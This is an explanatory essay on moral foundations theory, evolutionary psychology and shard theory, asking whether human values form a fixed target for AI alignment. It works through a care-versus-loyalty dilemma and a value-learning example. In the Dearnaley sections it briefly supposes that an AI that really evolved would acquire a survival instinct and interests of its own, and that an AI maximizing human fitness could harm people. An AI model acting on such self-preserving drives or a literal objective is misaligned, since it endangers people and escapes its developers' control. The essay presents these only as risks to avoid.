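# Evolved moral foundations and whether human values are a fixed target for AI alignment

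## What moral foundations are and what it means to align an AI with human values

Moral foundations theory is a social psychology account of where moral judgement comes from. According to the theory, people are born with the beginnings of several moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), which each culture develops into a full morality of its own. AI alignment is research on making AI systems act on what people want or value. The theory is relevant to developers who want a system to serve human values because the inherited part of human morality might give them a fixed target.

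Suppose a woman uses an AI assistant to handle her correspondence. She has learned that her brother, who works nights at a nursing home, sleeps through his shifts. Last month a resident lay on the floor for three hours after a fall. She has written to the home's manager but cannot bring herself to send the message, so she tells the assistant to decide for her. Concern for the residents favours sending it, but her brother would lose his job, and loyalty to him favours keeping the matter within the family. Most people would feel pulled both ways, so a designer's instruction to follow human values does not determine what the assistant should do with the message.

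### The first draft and its editing

The psychologists Haidt and Joseph first stated the theory in *Intuitive ethics* (2004). They compared five earlier works: two on what is universal in human societies, two on what varies between cultures, and one on the building blocks of morality in other primates. Then they counted how many of the five mentioned each kind of social situation that people or chimpanzees judge good or bad. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity based on other research, and named group membership as the best candidate for a fifth concern. For each concern they proposed a mental module, a mechanism that reacts to a certain pattern of events with a flash of approval or disapproval. Virtues develop from these reactions with experience. For example, a child who hears a story about a cruel person feels sympathy for the victim, and adults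 use many such occasions to teach the child the virtue of kindness.

*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) lists five moral foundations and ties each to a problem that human ancestors faced for a very long time. It also distinguishes the events that originally triggered each moral response from the much wider set that triggers it now.

| Foundation | Recurrent problem | Original triggers | Current triggers |
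|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting and caring for children | Distress or need in one's own child | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation, deception | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines |
| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | A threat or challenge to the group | Sports teams, nations |
| Authority | Forging useful relationships within hierarchies | Signs of high and low rank | Bosses, respected professionals |
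| Purity (the authors' "sanctity") | Avoiding communicable disease | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, "deviant" sexuality |

The nursing home's residents are elderly strangers, very different from the original triggers of care. The sister is still concerned about them, as she is about people in newspaper stories.

Graham and colleagues define "innate" as "organized in advance of experience", a phrase they take from the psychologist Gary Marcus along with his comparison of the mind to a book. Genes write a first draft, starting before birth and continuing through childhood. Experience then revises it, mostly in childhood and to a lesser extent in adult life. (Innateness in this sense is a different matter from heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with their genetic differences.)

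Graham and colleagues take their model of how a draft can steer learning from a 1988 experiment by Mineka and Cook. Young rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes watched a video of an adult monkey reacting with fear to either a plastic snake or plastic flowers. One viewing taught them to fear the snake but not the flowers, so something in the monkeys made fear of snakes easier to learn. Graham and colleagues think moral learning probably works the same way. They guess that children readily learn revenge from angry role models but learn to love their enemies only with great difficulty. This is an analogy, since the monkeys learned a fear and not a moral rule.

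They illustrate the editing with two girls. One grows up in a traditional Hindu household, where children often bow to elders, guests and, in worship, the gods. As an adult, she starts to bow automatically when she meets a respected politician. The other grows up in a secular American home without this practice and may reach adulthood with no particular skill at detecting rank or showing deference to it. She is also more likely to hold anti-authoritarian values. On this account, both girls began with the same authority foundation. A designer who wanted to copy the inherited part of morality would therefore copy a set of predispositions to learn, which experience always shapes before either girl acts on them.

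No one can read the draft off a single adult or culture, so Graham and colleagues infer it by comparing many societies. They also claim that moral judgement comes mainly from fast intuition, and that reasoning follows, mostly to justify the verdict to others. They argue that there are several foundations because there were several problems to solve, whereas Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology, held that all virtue comes down to justice. They write that the theory would have to be abandoned if any of its four claims (the draft, the editing, the priority of intuition, the plurality of foundations) turned out false. They are much less committed to the list of foundations itself, which they expected to change. They also call the project descriptive, meaning that it concerns what people find right and wrong and leaves open what is right.

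### Questionnaires and profiles

Psychologists usually measure the foundations by asking people about them. The older Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ-1, has two kinds of question. In the 2008 form (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), respondents first rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. For care, one consideration is "whether or not someone cared for someone weak or vulnerable". Respondents then rate how much they agree with statements. For loyalty, one statement is that people should be loyal to their family members "even when they have done something wrong". The sister's dilemma is close to a conflict between these two items. Each answer is on a scale from 0 to 5, and the six answers for each foundation add up to a score between 0 and 30. Two dummy questions, one of them about whether somebody was good at maths, catch people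 who are not paying attention.

In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) used data from 25 populations to develop MFQ-2, a replacement for MFQ-1. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the societies psychologists have studied most.) MFQ-1 had measured poorly in many countries, and critics had complained that its single fairness score left out concern about inequality. MFQ-2 splits fairness into equality, which covers equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which covers reward according to merit or contribution. The two are separate scales, because a person can want merit to count and also want less inequality.

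The 36 items in MFQ-2 are all statements, such as "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue". Respondents rate each one from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well). Each of the six foundations has six statements, and a person's average ratings for the foundations form their foundation profile. A group's profile consists of its members' average scores. In a sample of about 830 Americans, Zakharin and Bates (2026), in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, found averages of 4.05 for care, 3.63 for proportionality, 3.01 for authority, 2.88 for equality, 2.81 for loyalty and 2.26 for purity.

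Such a profile is a coarse summary, and what it measures depends on the wording of the questionnaire's statements. The six loyalty statements in MFQ-2 concern one's country, one's community and sports teams, and none mentions family. The sister's MFQ-2 loyalty score would therefore give a designer no direct information about how much she values loyalty to her brother.

Researchers also sort the foundations into two families. Care and fairness (in MFQ-2, equality) are the individualizing foundations, because they centre on protecting individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, because they centre on holding groups together. Proportionality's place is less settled, but Zakharin and Bates count it as binding. In the nursing-home case, an individualizing concern conflicts with a binding one.

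### Alignment targets and learning from choices

An alignment target is the set of values, preferences or norms that an AI system ought to act on. Writing a target down in advance is hard, so designers often use value learning, in which the system infers its target from people's behaviour, their judgements about cases, or their feedback on its answers.

A made-up example shows how the inference runs. The sister's assistant has a record of twelve free Saturdays. On each she could either help a relative or take a shift at a food bank, and she chose the relative nine times. The designers assume that she gives some weight C to care and some weight L to loyalty, that a food-bank shift offers one unit of care, and that helping a relative offers one unit of loyalty. They also assume that she tends to pick the option with more weight behind it, though not every time. A common way to express "tends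 to" is the logistic rule:

P(relative) = 1 / (1 + e^(C − L))

Nine out of twelve is 0.75, and the rule yields 0.75 when L exceeds C by about 1.1. The system has learned this difference and can now make a sensible prediction for the thirteenth Saturday. Chatbot developers commonly fit the same rule to people's comparisons between pairs of answers.

The assistant must then decide whether to send the message about the brother. Suppose the danger to the residents amounts to two units of care and the brother's job to one unit of loyalty. The assistant then has to compare 2C with L. If C is 0.5 and L is 1.6, loyalty outweighs care by 1.6 to 1.0 and the assistant doesn't send the message. If C is 2 and L is 3.1, care outweighs loyalty by 4.0 to 3.1 and it does. L exceeds C by 1.1 in both cases, so both pairs of values fit the twelve Saturdays equally well. More Saturdays of the same sort would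 not help the designers tell the pairs apart, and they would need choices in which the amounts of care and loyalty at stake varied.

Even then, two of the assumptions are questionable. The rule treats the sister's choices as evidence of what she values, but she may only be responding to the fact that her relatives phone her and the food bank doesn't. The rule also holds C and L constant from the first Saturday to the last.

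Designers also have to decide what kind of thing the target is. In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) separate two tasks for language models. In the moral value problem, a model has to predict how a population's judgements on a question would be distributed. In the moral norm problem, it has to reach a judgement by reasoning validly from the principles of an ethical theory, applied to the relevant features of the case. If sixty people in a hundred would send the message, a model that reproduces the sixty-forty split has done the first task perfectly, but it may have no justification for sending or not sending it. Kierans and colleagues say moral foundations questionnaires belong to the moral value problem, and they object when researchers use them as evidence that a model can apply moral principles.

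### Three senses of "fixed"

Whether human values offer a fixed target depends on what "fixed" means. It can mean stable over time, shared among people, or determinate, meaning specific enough to settle what to do. An argument that establishes one of these may not establish the others.

Atari and colleagues cite a mourning rule from the anthropologist Richard Shweder's work in India. Among Brahmins, it is wrong for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. This is about as determinate as a moral rule gets, since anyone can check whether the son has kept it, but Western cultures see nothing wrong in either act.

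Care is nearly the reverse. Most people endorse it strongly, at least in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the samples that Zakharin and Bates studied, average scores in those countries were 4.05 and 3.98 out of 5, respectively, with answers bunched near the top of the scale. But as Kierans and colleagues point out, people who care about harm can reach very different verdicts. A utilitarian adds up the harms to everyone affected, while a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, whatever the total. The sister may be certain that the resident's suffering matters and still not know whether to send the message.

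In the same data, care scores had no significant relation to age, while loyalty scores were higher among older people in both countries. Zakharin and Bates warn that these results cannot show that loyalty grows over a lifetime or that care stays stable, because they compared different people of different ages. Older respondents may score higher on loyalty because they have aged or because they grew up in another period. The average for care could also be flat even if individuals' scores rose and fell.

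Values could be stable without being shared. In *When morality opposes justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) proposed as a first approximation that political liberals value virtues based on care and fairness, while conservatives value virtues based on all five foundations. If nobody in either camp ever changed their mind, each camp's values would be a stable target for alignment, but the two targets would still differ. A whole society may also drop a value more or less together. Haidt and Joseph describe purity as an important idea in Europe from antiquity to the Victorian age that began to fade in the twentieth century.

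### Four positions on the target

People who accept most of this can still disagree about what an AI should aim at. Some would aim at the evolved core, the part of moral psychology that people share because natural selection shaped it, and treat the cultural edits as local variation. An assistant built this way would look for what nearly everyone would feel about the resident and the brother. Others give more weight to the cultural edits and treat values as changing. They would want the assistant to keep learning from the sister as she changes, and to be careful about how its own advice changes her.

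Moral intuitions may also be bad guides, however stable they are. A response that helped our ancestors form winning coalitions did not evolve to guide decisions in a nursing home, and on this view the system should correct evolved intuitions before acting on them. One proposed way to do this is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to align AI with what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Under the remaining position, the system represents many foundation profiles instead of aiming at a single target. The assistant might then show the sister how people who weigh care and loyalty differently would answer, and ask which of them she agrees with before it does anything with the message.

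## The case for taking a shared evolved core as the target

An AI that is meant to infer human values and act on them needs a description of what those values are, and researchers have not agreed on one, as Sotala complains in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. People who favour the evolved core think evolutionary theory can supply the description. On their view, human values are the preferences about outcomes that natural selection gave our species. These would be much the same everywhere, because all people inherited them, and they would change slowly, because genes do.

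### Defining values by their origin

Dearnaley (2025) argues for this definition in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He starts from doubts about Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because it is hard to tell whether the extrapolation would settle on an answer, or whether there is only one answer for it to settle on. He would prefer a definition from an established science that explains why people value things as well as what they value. It should also identify when people's values are likely to mislead them, for instance in conditions very unlike those in which they evolved.

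His candidate is evolutionary psychology, which explains behaviour by the selection pressures that shaped it. An earlier post of his, *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, gives a reason for looking there. Physics and chemistry contain no goals, but psychology is full of them, so goals must enter somewhere in between. He thinks they enter with evolution, because selection favours organisms that act to bring about conditions in which they survive and reproduce. An AI can have whatever goals its makers give it, but the makers got their own goals from evolution. Even if another machine built the AI, the chain of makers leads back to an evolved creature.

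Dearnaley defines human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people, as social animals, prefer. His examples include flowers, seashores, temperatures around 75°F, honesty and a limited freedom. Some of these adaptations directly serve a person and their kin, such as the wish for all the money in every bank in town. Others are compromises that let people live together in groups, such as the sense that nearly all of that money belongs to someone else. In the nursing-home case, the sister's wish to protect her brother's job probably comes more from the first kind, and her concern for the residents more from the second.

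The target is what people want, not their reproductive success. Dearnaley's *Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026) restates his proposal as a list of statements that developers could train an AI to accept. He notes there that an AI that directly maximized human fitness might turn people into bacteria, since the same resources could support vastly more of them.

Dearnaley still has to say whose wants count. He classes an AI, like a beaver's dam, as part of what the biologist Richard Dawkins called the extended phenotype, the effects that an animal's genes have outside its body. The dam exists for the beavers' benefit, and in his view an AI should likewise exist for ours and have no interests of its own. A dam serves a single family, but people live in much larger groups, and he argues that the sense of fairness that evolved in such groups makes every member count. Because trade now joins most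 of the world into one society, he includes every human being and, to some extent, our dogs and cats.

He also concludes that people should not give moral weight to an aligned AI. The impulse to do so evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, and he thinks following it with a very capable machine could get everyone killed. He admits that this conclusion feels wrong to people now. He is overriding a common moral intuition because of its possible consequences, so his target cannot just be the intuitions people currently have.

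Readers of the post raised a more basic worry: human motives include ambition and the desire to dominate, so an AI that copied them would be dangerous. Dearnaley agrees, and replies that he wants an AI to serve human values without having human drives. For example, most people would say they support everyone's right not to be killed, especially their own. An aligned AI would keep the general principle and drop the special concern for itself. This deals with ambition in the AI, but some people will still want power over others, and the AI's job is to give people what they want. The evolved compromises would have to restrain that wish, as they restrain the wish for the money in the bank.

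Dearnaley imagines AIs already aligned well enough to want to learn human values. When they ask what "human values" means, he would refer them to evolutionary psychology, and value learning would then become an empirical research programme for people and AIs together. He expects this to require a nearly complete evolutionary psychology of humans, and probably great progress in neurology and psychology, but it still seems more tractable to him than settling moral philosophy. He admits that evolutionary psychology is nowhere near ready, because hypotheses about the evolution of social primates are much easier to invent than to test. But he thinks its current content is probably enough to teach an AI not to kill everyone.

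Dearnaley places his proposal in descriptive evolutionary ethics, which explains the morality people have, and does not mean it to show what is really right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes this branch from prescriptive evolutionary ethics. Dearnaley leaves aside whether an evolutionary origin counts against a value, which Dale and Saad (2024) examine in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. When an inherited desire causes harm in modern conditions, as the taste for sugar can, he falls back on a procedure much like CEV.

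### Mammals, genes and the requirements of human life

Sarma and Hay gave biology a smaller role in an earlier paper, *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016). They divide human values into what we share with other mammals, what human cognition adds, and what several thousand years of social and cultural evolution have added. For the mammalian part, they rely on a book by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems common to all mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The circuits for these systems lie mostly below the cortex. The care system, for example, produces tenderness towards offspring, and the panic or grief system produces the distress of a young animal that has lost its caregiver.

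Sarma and Hay would use mammalian values as a prior, the set of assumptions that a learning system starts with and revises as it watches people. They say explicitly that these values are not the same as human values. A good prior helps when behaviour is ambiguous. Two pairs of weights fitted the sister's twelve Saturdays equally well, and only the pair with the larger weight on care favoured sending the message. If knowledge of mammals had made that pair four times as probable as the other before the assistant saw any of her choices, it would still be four times as probable afterwards, because her choices were equally likely under both. The assistant would then lean towards sending the message.

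Sarma and Hay hope for this kind of advantage, since a system that needs fewer examples has fewer chances to do harm while it learns. But in this case the prior alone determines the conclusion, and the record of Saturdays would not reveal a mistake in it. The four-to-one figure is also invented. A list of seven emotional systems does not show how much weight a particular woman gives to care.

They also suggest that a shared core could make moral conflicts less deep than they look. Suppose two friends disagree about whether to eat Indian or Italian food. One wants spice and the other wants noodles, so a Thai restaurant suits both. A very capable AI might find similar solutions to conflicts between cultures. But the example works because the friends' underlying wants are compatible. No restaurant would resolve the disagreement if each friend mainly wanted to be the one who decides.

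Biologists can also compare AI alignment with the way genes direct brains. Genes act too slowly to steer an animal from moment to moment, so they build a brain that learns and determine much of what it will treat as a reward. In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this arrangement. Each artificial creature had one neural network that chose actions and another that judged how well things were going. The creature's genes fixed the second network for life. The simulated world contained food, obstacles and predators but provided no reward signal, so a creature whose second network judged badly could get better at running towards predators. Over many generations, selection favoured creatures that judged well and so learned useful behaviour quickly.

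Real animals have many such inherited judgements, about food, mates, predators and disease, and these often conflict. A gazelle wants the green shoots but also wants to avoid the lions near them. If human brains work in the same way, the evolved core is a collection of particular concerns, and a single formula is unlikely to capture it. An immense number of animals died with badly adjusted reward systems, but this is weak evidence of how hard the problem would be for an engineer, because evolution proceeds by trial and error whether a problem is easy or hard. The deaths are therefore a weaker warning about AI than some people think, even though we must not fail so often with AI.

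Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, look for a stable target that doesn't depend on reward systems or intuitions. They ask what human existence requires and arrive at five values: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. People need these things however they feel about them, so a change in moral feeling would not change the target. It is much less clear how the five values would help with an ordinary dilemma. The residents and the brother all need to survive and to belong to a society, but this doesn't tell the assistant how to weigh his job against their safety.

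### Cooperation in sixty societies

Most of these proposals depend on people sharing a good deal of their morality. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested whether they do. Their theory, morality-as-cooperation, treats morality as a set of biological and cultural solutions to the problems people face when they could gain by cooperating. Using game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, they identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour:

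- helping kin
- helping one's group
- returning favours and injuries
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources
- respecting what others already possess

Bravery and deference are on the list because rivals can settle a dispute without a damaging fight if they display their strength and the weaker one gives way. The theory predicts that every culture will regard all seven as good, except where one interferes with some larger cooperation.

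The researchers used a standard random sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world. For each society, an archive holds at least 1,200 pages of description, and at least one trained ethnographer with a working knowledge of the language had stayed there for more than a year. The researchers searched the archive and found 3,460 paragraphs, from 603 sources, that might bear on morality. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then went through the 1,426 paragraphs that looked relevant.

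The researchers collected 962 observations of a moral attitude to one of the seven behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people. According to one ethnographer, they admired a person who stole openly because it showed he was not intimidated by others. But seven other paragraphs show the Chuuk approving of respect for property. The researchers found no significant difference between regions in how often the seven values appeared.

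Before discussion, agreement between the two sets of codes was only 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For dividing disputed resources it was 0.14, because the third coder had included sharing of every kind. The three coders then resolved all their differences through discussion. They had disagreed about whether a paragraph showed approval at all, but none had seen approval where another saw disapproval, so these disputes could hardly have reversed the main finding.

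The coding rules probably matter more. A mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough to count as approval, and both phrases already sound approving. The record also has many gaps. The average society had evidence for 4.4 of the seven values, and fairness, defined as the division of disputed resources, had evidence from the fewest societies. If an ethnographer didn't mention a value, we can't tell whether the society held it. The study is therefore strong evidence that societies rarely condemn these behaviours, but weaker evidence that every society holds all seven values.

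Curry and colleagues' work is better evidence that people share these values than that they inherit them. They count inventions and institutions, along with instincts, among the solutions to problems of cooperation. People in many places could have worked out for themselves that one person should cut the cake and the other choose. That would make little difference to a designer who only wants a target that most people accept, but it would matter to one who wants a target that resists change, because people can give up an invention.

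*Against Coercion* (2026) extends the reasoning about cooperation beyond humans. If certain norms are stable strategies for any intelligent social being, an AI might arrive at them through convergent evolution, as unrelated animals arrive at similar bodies. The argument requires that AI evolve in conditions relevantly similar to ours and acquire a robust disposition to care for humanity. Dearnaley, by contrast, thinks an AI that really evolved would acquire a survival instinct and interests of its own, and he regards breeding one as a risk to human existence. His worry seems better founded, since norms that keep peace within a group need not protect outsiders who have little to offer it.

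Researchers also disagree about what the core contains. Curry and colleagues' cooperation list leaves out care and purity, two of the five moral foundations. They consider care too general, because it covers kindness to kin, friends and strangers, and they see no stated link between purity and cooperation. Panksepp and Biven's list includes care but has no system for fairness or loyalty. The choice of list would affect the sister's assistant. On the cooperation list, her brother comes under helping kin, but the suffering of elderly strangers has no entry of its own and would have to be counted under helping members of her group.

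### Group loyalty and conditional values

Much of this shared morality favours one's own side, as the coding instructions for the 60-society study show. Coders looked for approval of favouring group members and going to war to defend the group as examples of helping the group. For respect for property, they looked for approval of not stealing, at least from one's own group. A critic commenting on Dearnaley's post similarly argued that values derived from evolution will tend to favour "my tribe", and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development.

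Dearnaley replied that in a world of eight billion people, some of them in nuclear-armed alliances, an intelligent species ought to treat the whole species as its tribe. The critic answered that technologically advanced tribalists are destroying each other right now. Dearnaley's advice may well be good, but it comes from reasoning about modern conditions, whereas the inherited sense of fairness concerns how members of a group should treat one another, not who belongs to the group. Elsewhere in the post, he argues that overriding our instincts on reflection is itself an adaptation. If so, the evolved core includes whatever people would conclude after enough reflection, which brings his definition much closer to the CEV he found too vague.

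Shared genes can also leave people with conflicting values. The same critic pointed out that people have different blood types even though they all belong to one species. Dearnaley has two replies. His definition covers only what the great majority of people agree on, and some disagreements may come from a single inherited rule whose effect depends on circumstances. His example is the balance between individual freedom and social cohesion. If people who grew up when their society seemed to be in danger consistently gave more weight to cohesion, that tendency might be an adaptation, and "human values" would then include a rule to give cohesion more weight if you grew up in danger.

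Suppose the sister grew up during a civil war and her closest friend grew up in a peaceful town. They might have quite different foundation profiles but share the rule that produced them. Biologists call this plasticity, which means that an inherited trait can develop differently in different environments. An AI could then treat the rule as stable and shared, and learn about each woman's childhood to predict her values. This is the best way to defend a fixed target against the variety of human morals, because it makes some of that variety evidence for a common core.

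The answer needs two kinds of evidence. Researchers would have to show that the weight people give to cohesion varies with the danger they grew up in, which they can measure. They would also have to show that this tendency evolved because it was useful, a kind of hypothesis that Dearnaley finds easy to propose and hard to test. Without the second kind of evidence, a designer could call almost any difference between cultures a conditional adaptation, and the definition would exclude very little. The rule also doesn't settle what to do when the two women disagree about a law that has to apply to both of them.

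The inherited part of human values may not stay fixed either. *Constitutional AI Alignment* argues that our genes currently place strong limits on how far cultural values can drift. Those limits will probably weaken as people develop technology to change human motivation, especially if heritable gene editing becomes common.

A last objection is that the definition is too loose to use. The critic argued that a value should at least help someone make a decision, and that developers could aim to build AIs that don't want to kill people without mentioning human values. Dearnaley accepts that evolved preferences rank only some outcomes against others. He expects this because a flexible species should form different societies in different circumstances, and he sees the questions these preferences leave open as design choices. But he thinks human preferences about extinction are about as clear as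 they could be. He would treat survival as a hard constraint and have an AI pursue human flourishing within it, while avoiding any irreversible step that people might later regret. An AI that plans cities should also know that people like flowers, and plant some for that reason. People's evolved intuitions can differ on many questions, including whether to send the message about the brother.

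## The case that values are built in each lifetime and rewritten by culture

Some AI safety researchers think the evolved core contains very few values, contrary to the assumption behind aligning an AI with it. On their view, natural selection gave people a brain that learns, along with rewards and attention biases that steer the learning, and each person builds values from experience. The sister, they would say, cares about her brother's job because she grew up with him, found his company rewarding and came to care what happened to him, not because she inherited that concern.

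### What genes can point to

One version of this view is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in a series of online essays in 2022. A "shard" is an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that certain situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, uses the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. Eventually the person has a friendship shard, which favours seeing friends when the chance comes up.

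Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that genes can't directly reward thoughts about friends. Turner compares genes to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree during training, but nobody knows beforehand where in the network that concept will end up or how the network will encode it, so the engineer can't write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the AI thinks there are. People likewise learn what death or family is, and the neurons that store these concepts aren't in a predictable place. Turner infers that genes can't build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about family, suspects a scam or is dealing with a person of higher status. Cheating and rank are what the fairness and authority foundations are supposed to respond to.

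The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye, however, lie in predictable places, so genes could wire them to a crude detector for cute faces that triggers reward.

One objection is that brains may learn concepts in much the same relative positions, so genes could still find them. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop dramatically different functional areas. A circuit that checked the usual location for the concept of a person would check the wrong place in their brains, so it can't be what makes them care about others. He put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at about 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and later lowered it to 3%. The last change came partly from a 1950s dispute over whether pecking is innate in chicks. Lorenz had said it was, but Lehrman cited research by Kuo that traced it to movements the chick made inside the egg.

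Pope draws out what this implies about evolution. Selection acted on the learning process and the reward circuits, and never directly on values. Once we know someone's circuits, how they learn and what surroundings they grew up in, their evolutionary history adds nothing to a prediction of their values. The chain runs:

genes → reward circuits and biases of attention → learning in a particular childhood → adult values

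This chain doesn't establish that values vary much or that adults change them easily. If most people have similar circuits, and most childhoods include hunger, pain, playmates and a caregiver, people may end up with similar values. A value formed through reward can also persist when giving it up would bring more reward. Pope notes that most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a family member they loved.

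### Drives that steer the learning

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher (according to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*), agrees that people learn their concepts but gives innate drives a larger role. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), the third post of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, and its output is useless at first. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified reactions and sends the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem. Squirrel and human cortexes learn in vaguely similar ways, but in his simplified example, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards high social status. He argues in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that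 even the desires for compassion and justice come directly or indirectly from such innate rewards.

The reward circuits people inherit are simple compared with the values that result from them. One commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory from behaviour genetics, guesses that describing the circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

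Byrnes still has to explain how a reaction gets attached to a concept that genes can't locate. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) uses a spider as an example. The brainstem contains a crude detector for skittering shapes. When it fires, the body tenses and attention jumps from any daydream to the spider. Another part of the brain learns to predict the tension from the person's current thoughts, which are now about the spider. Afterwards, the word "spider" alone can make the person jittery. Without the jump in attention, the brain might have attached the fear to the daydream.

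Byrnes thinks drives of this sort underlie loyalty, disgust and the sense of justice, but he does not expect each English word for a motive to have its own circuit. If he is right, the moral foundations may be names for common results of learning rather than separately inherited traits. Graham and colleagues could probably accept that, since they treat their list as provisional. It would be a bigger problem for a designer who hoped to copy the foundations one by one.

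Byrnes's best example of one drive with many results is what he calls Approval Reward, which makes us feel good when friends and people we admire think well of us, and bad when they don't. *Social drives 2* (2025) says this drive can make people honest, ruthless, clean or dishevelled, depending on whom they admire. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore people of forty. The drive also affects which of their own wishes people identify with. Someone whose friends admire solitary walks will regard the urge to stay in bed with a book as a weakness, while someone with studious friends may see the urge to go for a walk that way. Since the drive influences what people want to want, a designer who asks people for their considered preferences will partly be recording whom they admire.

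Byrnes is sure of the division of the brain and of how reactions attach to concepts, but much less sure of his account of particular social instincts. As far as he knows, neuroscientists have not yet found the groups of neurons that he thinks register friend and enemy.

He also disagrees with the simple view that childhood experience determines what an adult is like. When adults in one culture differ, he usually prefers to explain it by the strength of their innate drives, because of research on heritability. On this view, dispositions develop through childhood experience. He suspects that a child prone to social trauma would have found something else traumatic in another family. Heritability doesn't refute Turner, however. Turner observes that mathematical skill is heritable too, and doubts that genes contain any mathematics. Genes may only affect how well certain brain regions learn.

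Critics of Turner's post think he underrates what genes can do. One commenter pointed out that organisms were finding food, avoiding danger and reproducing long before they had brains like ours, so genes could set goals through the brain's sense of the body's internal state, which already summarises a great deal. Turner accepted much of this, though he couldn't see how it helped explain love of family. Another commenter cited imprinting, in which a simple inborn circuit picks out roughly the right object early in life and learning then takes over. These replies leave Turner's claim about direct detection mostly intact, but they weaken the conclusion that genes have little control over what learning produces.

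### Three kinds of purity from the same drives

Purity is a good test of the idea because people attach it to such different things. Suppose three girls care equally about approval and are born with the same strong reaction to the taste and smell of rotten food, which Byrnes counts among the cues the brainstem detects without learning.

The first girl's family doesn't eat pork. She has never smelled bad pork, but at a wedding she sees her mother grimace and push away a plate of pork. The girl feels a little of the same disgust and refuses the meat, and her grandmother praises her. After a few such occasions, the word "pork" makes her queasy. As an adult, she thinks it is wrong to eat pork even when nobody would find out.

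The second girl admires a youth leader at her church who describes sex before marriage as a stain that won't wash out. The talk of stains triggers a reaction she already has, and she attaches that reaction to sex, which she knows little about. Her friends all speak the same way. The third girl lives beside a river polluted by a tannery. She knows the smell before she learns the moral language from older teenagers at a protest. At thirty she feels roughly the same about a plastic bag in a wood as the first woman feels about pork.

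Nobody has followed this process in real children, and one could invent a similar story about as easily for a value that no one holds. But this story can be tested. If children learn the three concerns mainly through disgust, a fourth girl who barely reacts to rot should pick them up less readily. If they learn them mainly through approval, she should pick them up just as easily, provided she cares what others think.

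An AI given the girls' drives would have a dislike of rot and a wish for approval, but neither settles whether eating pork is wrong. Copying the adults' values instead would produce three different targets.

### Exclusion, inclusion and the water flea

Many people now extend moral concern to foreigners, and some extend it to animals. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think a fixed evolved core does not explain this, but that culture does, by changing the surroundings of whole populations. Those they call evoconservatives hold that such concern can't stretch much further, because human minds are attuned to markers of group membership. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell reply that the standard evolutionary account cannot explain the inclusive morality that already exists.

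Buchanan and Powell had proposed an alternative in an earlier article, *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016), which treats exclusive morality as a plastic response to signs of threat from outsiders during development. The book's chapter *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Inclusivist Moral Progress* illustrates this with water fleas. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so it is worth having only where predators are likely. According to a passage from the book quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the relevant signs for people are attack or exploitation by outsiders, competition for resources, and disease. Where these signs are absent, people may develop a more inclusive morality.

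This is the same sort of conditional rule that Dearnaley proposed for people who grow up in danger, but Buchanan and Powell use it to argue for change. They call inclusive morality a luxury good, widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. They add that it can erode when harsh conditions return, or when enough people believe they have returned. *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the University of Arizona Freedom Center's summary of the book, states that people can extend moral standing more widely only as far as they can create environments that favour doing so.

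The Notre Dame review notes that selection could have produced such a switch only if our ancestors had lived through both harsh and mild periods. Also, a flea's armour has one purpose, whereas a person can include foreigners in their moral concern, exclude animals from it, and change their mind about either. Ordinary learning from friends and rewards might explain this flexibility without any evolved switch.

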